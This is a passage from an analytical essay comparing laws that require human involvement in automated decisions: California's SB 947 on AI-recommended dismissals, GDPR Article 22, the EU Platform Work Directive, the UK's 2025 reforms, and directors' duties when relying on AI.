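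Because the rules overlap, an employer that does only what SB 947 requires could still violate the privacy agency's rules. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log may have corroborated the dismissal under SB 947 without being "involved" enough for the agency. The employer would then also have to give the employee advance notice and a chance to opt out or appeal.

### A dismissal under SB 947

Suppose the metals supplier has a warehouse in California. In August 2027, its software reports that a worker has picked an average of 58 orders per shift over six weeks, against a target of 75, and recommends dismissing him.

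If a supplier's system sends a worker a dismissal notice and nobody looks at the case, the supplier has relied solely on software. A supervisor's power to cancel the notice would probably not help the supplier, because she played no part in the decision. SB 947 doesn't forbid notices that take effect by default, but it requires someone to examine each case.

A supervisor who examines the case can check the figure of 58 against the scanner log and confirm it, but she may not discover that the foreman had moved the worker to the heaviest sheets, which take longer to pick. If she asks the foreman and he tells her, she should conclude that the output is misleading, and the supplier then can't use it to dismiss the worker.

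The employer may still be able to dismiss the worker, because employers in California can generally end a job at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or another law prevents it. SB 947 therefore gives some people more protection from software than from their managers. The worker would have a right under the law to an explanation if his manager had relied primarily on software to dismiss him, but not if the manager had simply acted on a whim.

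If the supervisor upholds the recommendation, the worker receives a separate notice in plain language when he learns of his dismissal. The notice must state that the supplier relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom he can contact. He can ask for a description of his data. If the description includes 58 orders per shift, he can point out that his orders were unusually heavy, but he will already have lost his job. SB 947 does not require the supplier to hear him before the decision or to reconsider it afterwards.

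The title of CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) overstates what the law requires. A person must corroborate the decision but does not have to meet the worker or consider whether dismissal is too harsh.

The worker can't sue under SB 947 himself, because legislators removed that right from the bill. He can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, and a public prosecutor can also bring a case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a supervisor two hours and costs $100, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above one in five. A court can also award damages and legal fees, which could matter much more to an employer that has dismissed hundreds of people this way.

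The law would require the same check whether the software wrongly dismissed one person in a million or one in ten. Human review can make accurate systems less accurate. Here, though, the supervisor can stop a dismissal, but the law doesn't require her to look for people the software should have dismissed, so her mistakes will mostly leave someone in a job. Legislators may reasonably prefer that to dismissing someone wrongly.

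### The European Union's general rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers loans and welfare payments as well as jobs. There are three exceptions, for decisions that:

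- are necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- have authorisation in EU or national law, with suitable safeguards
- have the person's explicit consent.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An employer would have trouble relying on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse it. None of the exceptions depends on whether the system is accurate.

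A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. On that reading, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant a detailed explanation, and the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

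In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real rather than formal authority. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells employers a score for each worker's performance. If managers nearly always dismiss the people with the lowest scores, a court may treat the score as the decision. California allows heavy reliance on a score if someone corroborates the result, whereas in the EU heavy reliance may bring the score under the general prohibition.

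A Dutch case shows that judges will check whether a claimed human review was meaningful. Uber had cut off several drivers for alleged fraud and said its staff had examined their cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered the company to give the drivers information about the decisions.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a firm treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. At present, an employer whose managers could decide on dismissals would struggle to show that it needed software to do so. Under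 the proposal, having those managers would no longer count against it.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to leave out this new version of Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The Commission's version could return in those talks, but the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new one.

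### Closing a platform worker's account

The clearest law reserving decisions for people is the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, even if they are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. This applies even if the worker consents or the software is accurate.

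The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The people who oversee the software need training and the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. SB 947 does not address this risk of punishment, so a supervisor in California may be afraid to contradict a system that her own managers chose.

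AI can still recommend closing the account. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to review each case, so a platform could try to comply by having someone approve the recommendation very quickly. A court would then have to decide whether a person had really made the decision, and the Uber case suggests that it would want evidence that the person did more than click a button.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A bad evaluation can lead a platform to change or stop using a system, but the ban on letting software close accounts applies however good the results are.

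EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A worker in a country that missed the deadline usually can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

### Britain's move towards permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, an organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone. It has to tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions, similar to the old ones, remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

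If the metals supplier had its warehouse in Britain, data protection law might therefore let software dismiss the slow worker, as long as a person would reconsider the decision if he asked. SB 947 requires a human check before the dismissal, whether or not the worker asks, but unlike the British law, it doesn't give him a chance to put his case.

Ordinary employment law may protect him more than either. British employees who qualify for protection from unfair dismissal can expect a meeting before the decision and an appeal after it, and a tribunal can increase their compensation if the employer unreasonably skipped these steps. In Germany, a dismissal is valid only if someone has signed it on paper, so software can't dismiss anyone by email. If there is a works council, the employer must also consult it first. These rules make fully automated dismissal difficult, although legislators wrote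 them without AI in mind.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a much broader principle. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that includes human oversight. His proposal is not law, and "control" could mean several things. The 2025 Act is compatible with a rule that people set a system's goals and can shut it down, but Britain would have to reverse part of its own reform if a person had to approve each important decision.

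### Directors who rely on AI

Company law in many places reserves board seats for people. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Germany has the same rule for management boards, and the UK requires at least one human director. SKAI, the AI system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, could not be a director of a Delaware company.

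This is a bright-line rule, but it determines only who holds formal authority. A human board that approved every proposal from an AI system would satisfy it. Directors' duties limit that kind of reliance.

British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may delegate work but must supervise it, as the High Court explained in 1999 after a single trader's losses had destroyed Barings Bank. Under this rule, the metals supplier's directors could let software set prices, but they would need to know its limits and receive reports on its results.

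American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that turns out badly if the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. The best-known exception is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a Delaware case from 1985. The board of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without a proper valuation. The court found the directors grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market price of the shares. A board that sold a company after a 20-minute look at an AI system's recommendation would risk a similar ruling. Delaware has since allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, so the threat is now weaker.

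Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute refers to officers, employees, committees and other persons, so it may not cover advice that comes directly from software. Directors are probably safer relying on a report from a finance team that used AI and checked the results.

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, analyses how courts might approach directors' use of AI in *Ownership and Trust* (2024). Directors have to own their decisions, but the law also lets them trust other people's work, because no board could do everything itself. A court would have to decide how far that trust can extend to AI. Directors can question an accountant about a valuation and notice when the answers don't add up. A language model will also answer questions, but the reasons it gives may differ from what produced its recommendation.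 The system's record on similar decisions would be a better basis for trust, but there may be hardly any record for something as rare as a takeover.

Unlike the ban on sole reliance, what the duty of care requires depends on how well an AI system performs. Relying on an untested system may be careless, but so might ignoring one that has forecast sales better than the company's staff for years. In theory, a duty that now discourages reliance on AI could one day require directors to consult it, though it would still not let them hand over the whole job.

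None of these rules reserves the choice of a company's purpose for people in the way Moor wanted. A board could adopt a purpose that AI had written, as long as the directors considered it properly and followed the company's procedures.

### Bright lines in form, procedures in practice

In practice, SB 947's ban on sole reliance is mainly a duty to follow a procedure. It resembles a bright-line rule because it covers a whole class of decisions regardless of how well AI performs, but an employer can comply by adding human review, and the software may still determine the outcome almost every time. The ban also mixes Kaplow's two ways of writing a law, rules and standards. It is fairly easy to establish whether anybody looked at a case, but courts will have to decide later what counts as relying "primarily" on a system.

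Other California laws are stricter. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, describes one that keeps licensed healthcare workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings and another that requires public school employees to be human. The school law reserves the whole job for a person, not just the final decision, so a school could not let AI do the work and have a human sign off on it. Like any bright-line rule, it also applies when an exception would be better, so a school could not replace a bad teacher with a better AI one.

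These laws only partly support the argument that employees deserve a decision from someone who understands their loss. The Platform Work Directive supports it most, because it requires a human being to make the decision, but it gives the worker a right to a review afterwards, not to a hearing beforehand. SB 947 is better suited to catching mistakes than to showing respect, and a reviewer who can use the system's own data won't catch every mistake.

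There is almost no evidence yet on whether these laws improve decisions. SB 947 has not taken effect, and the Platform Work Directive's deadline passed only days ago. Article 22 is older, but its court cases mainly show that judges will enforce it, not how many wrong decisions it has prevented or how many useful systems firms have given up because of it.

Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as pay rises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. The survey is weak evidence of how often managers let AI decide dismissals, because it combined dismissals with pay rises and other decisions.

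Compliance with such laws may be a problem. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human discretion. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check.

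SB 947 has the same weakness. An employer has to send a notice only if it relied primarily on a system, and a worker who receives no notice may never suspect that the employer used software. The rule that puts the burden of proof on employers helps only after someone has shown that the employer used a system. California could learn more by requiring large employers to report how often their reviewers reject a dismissal. If reporting started before July 2027, the state could compare figures from before and after the law takes effect.
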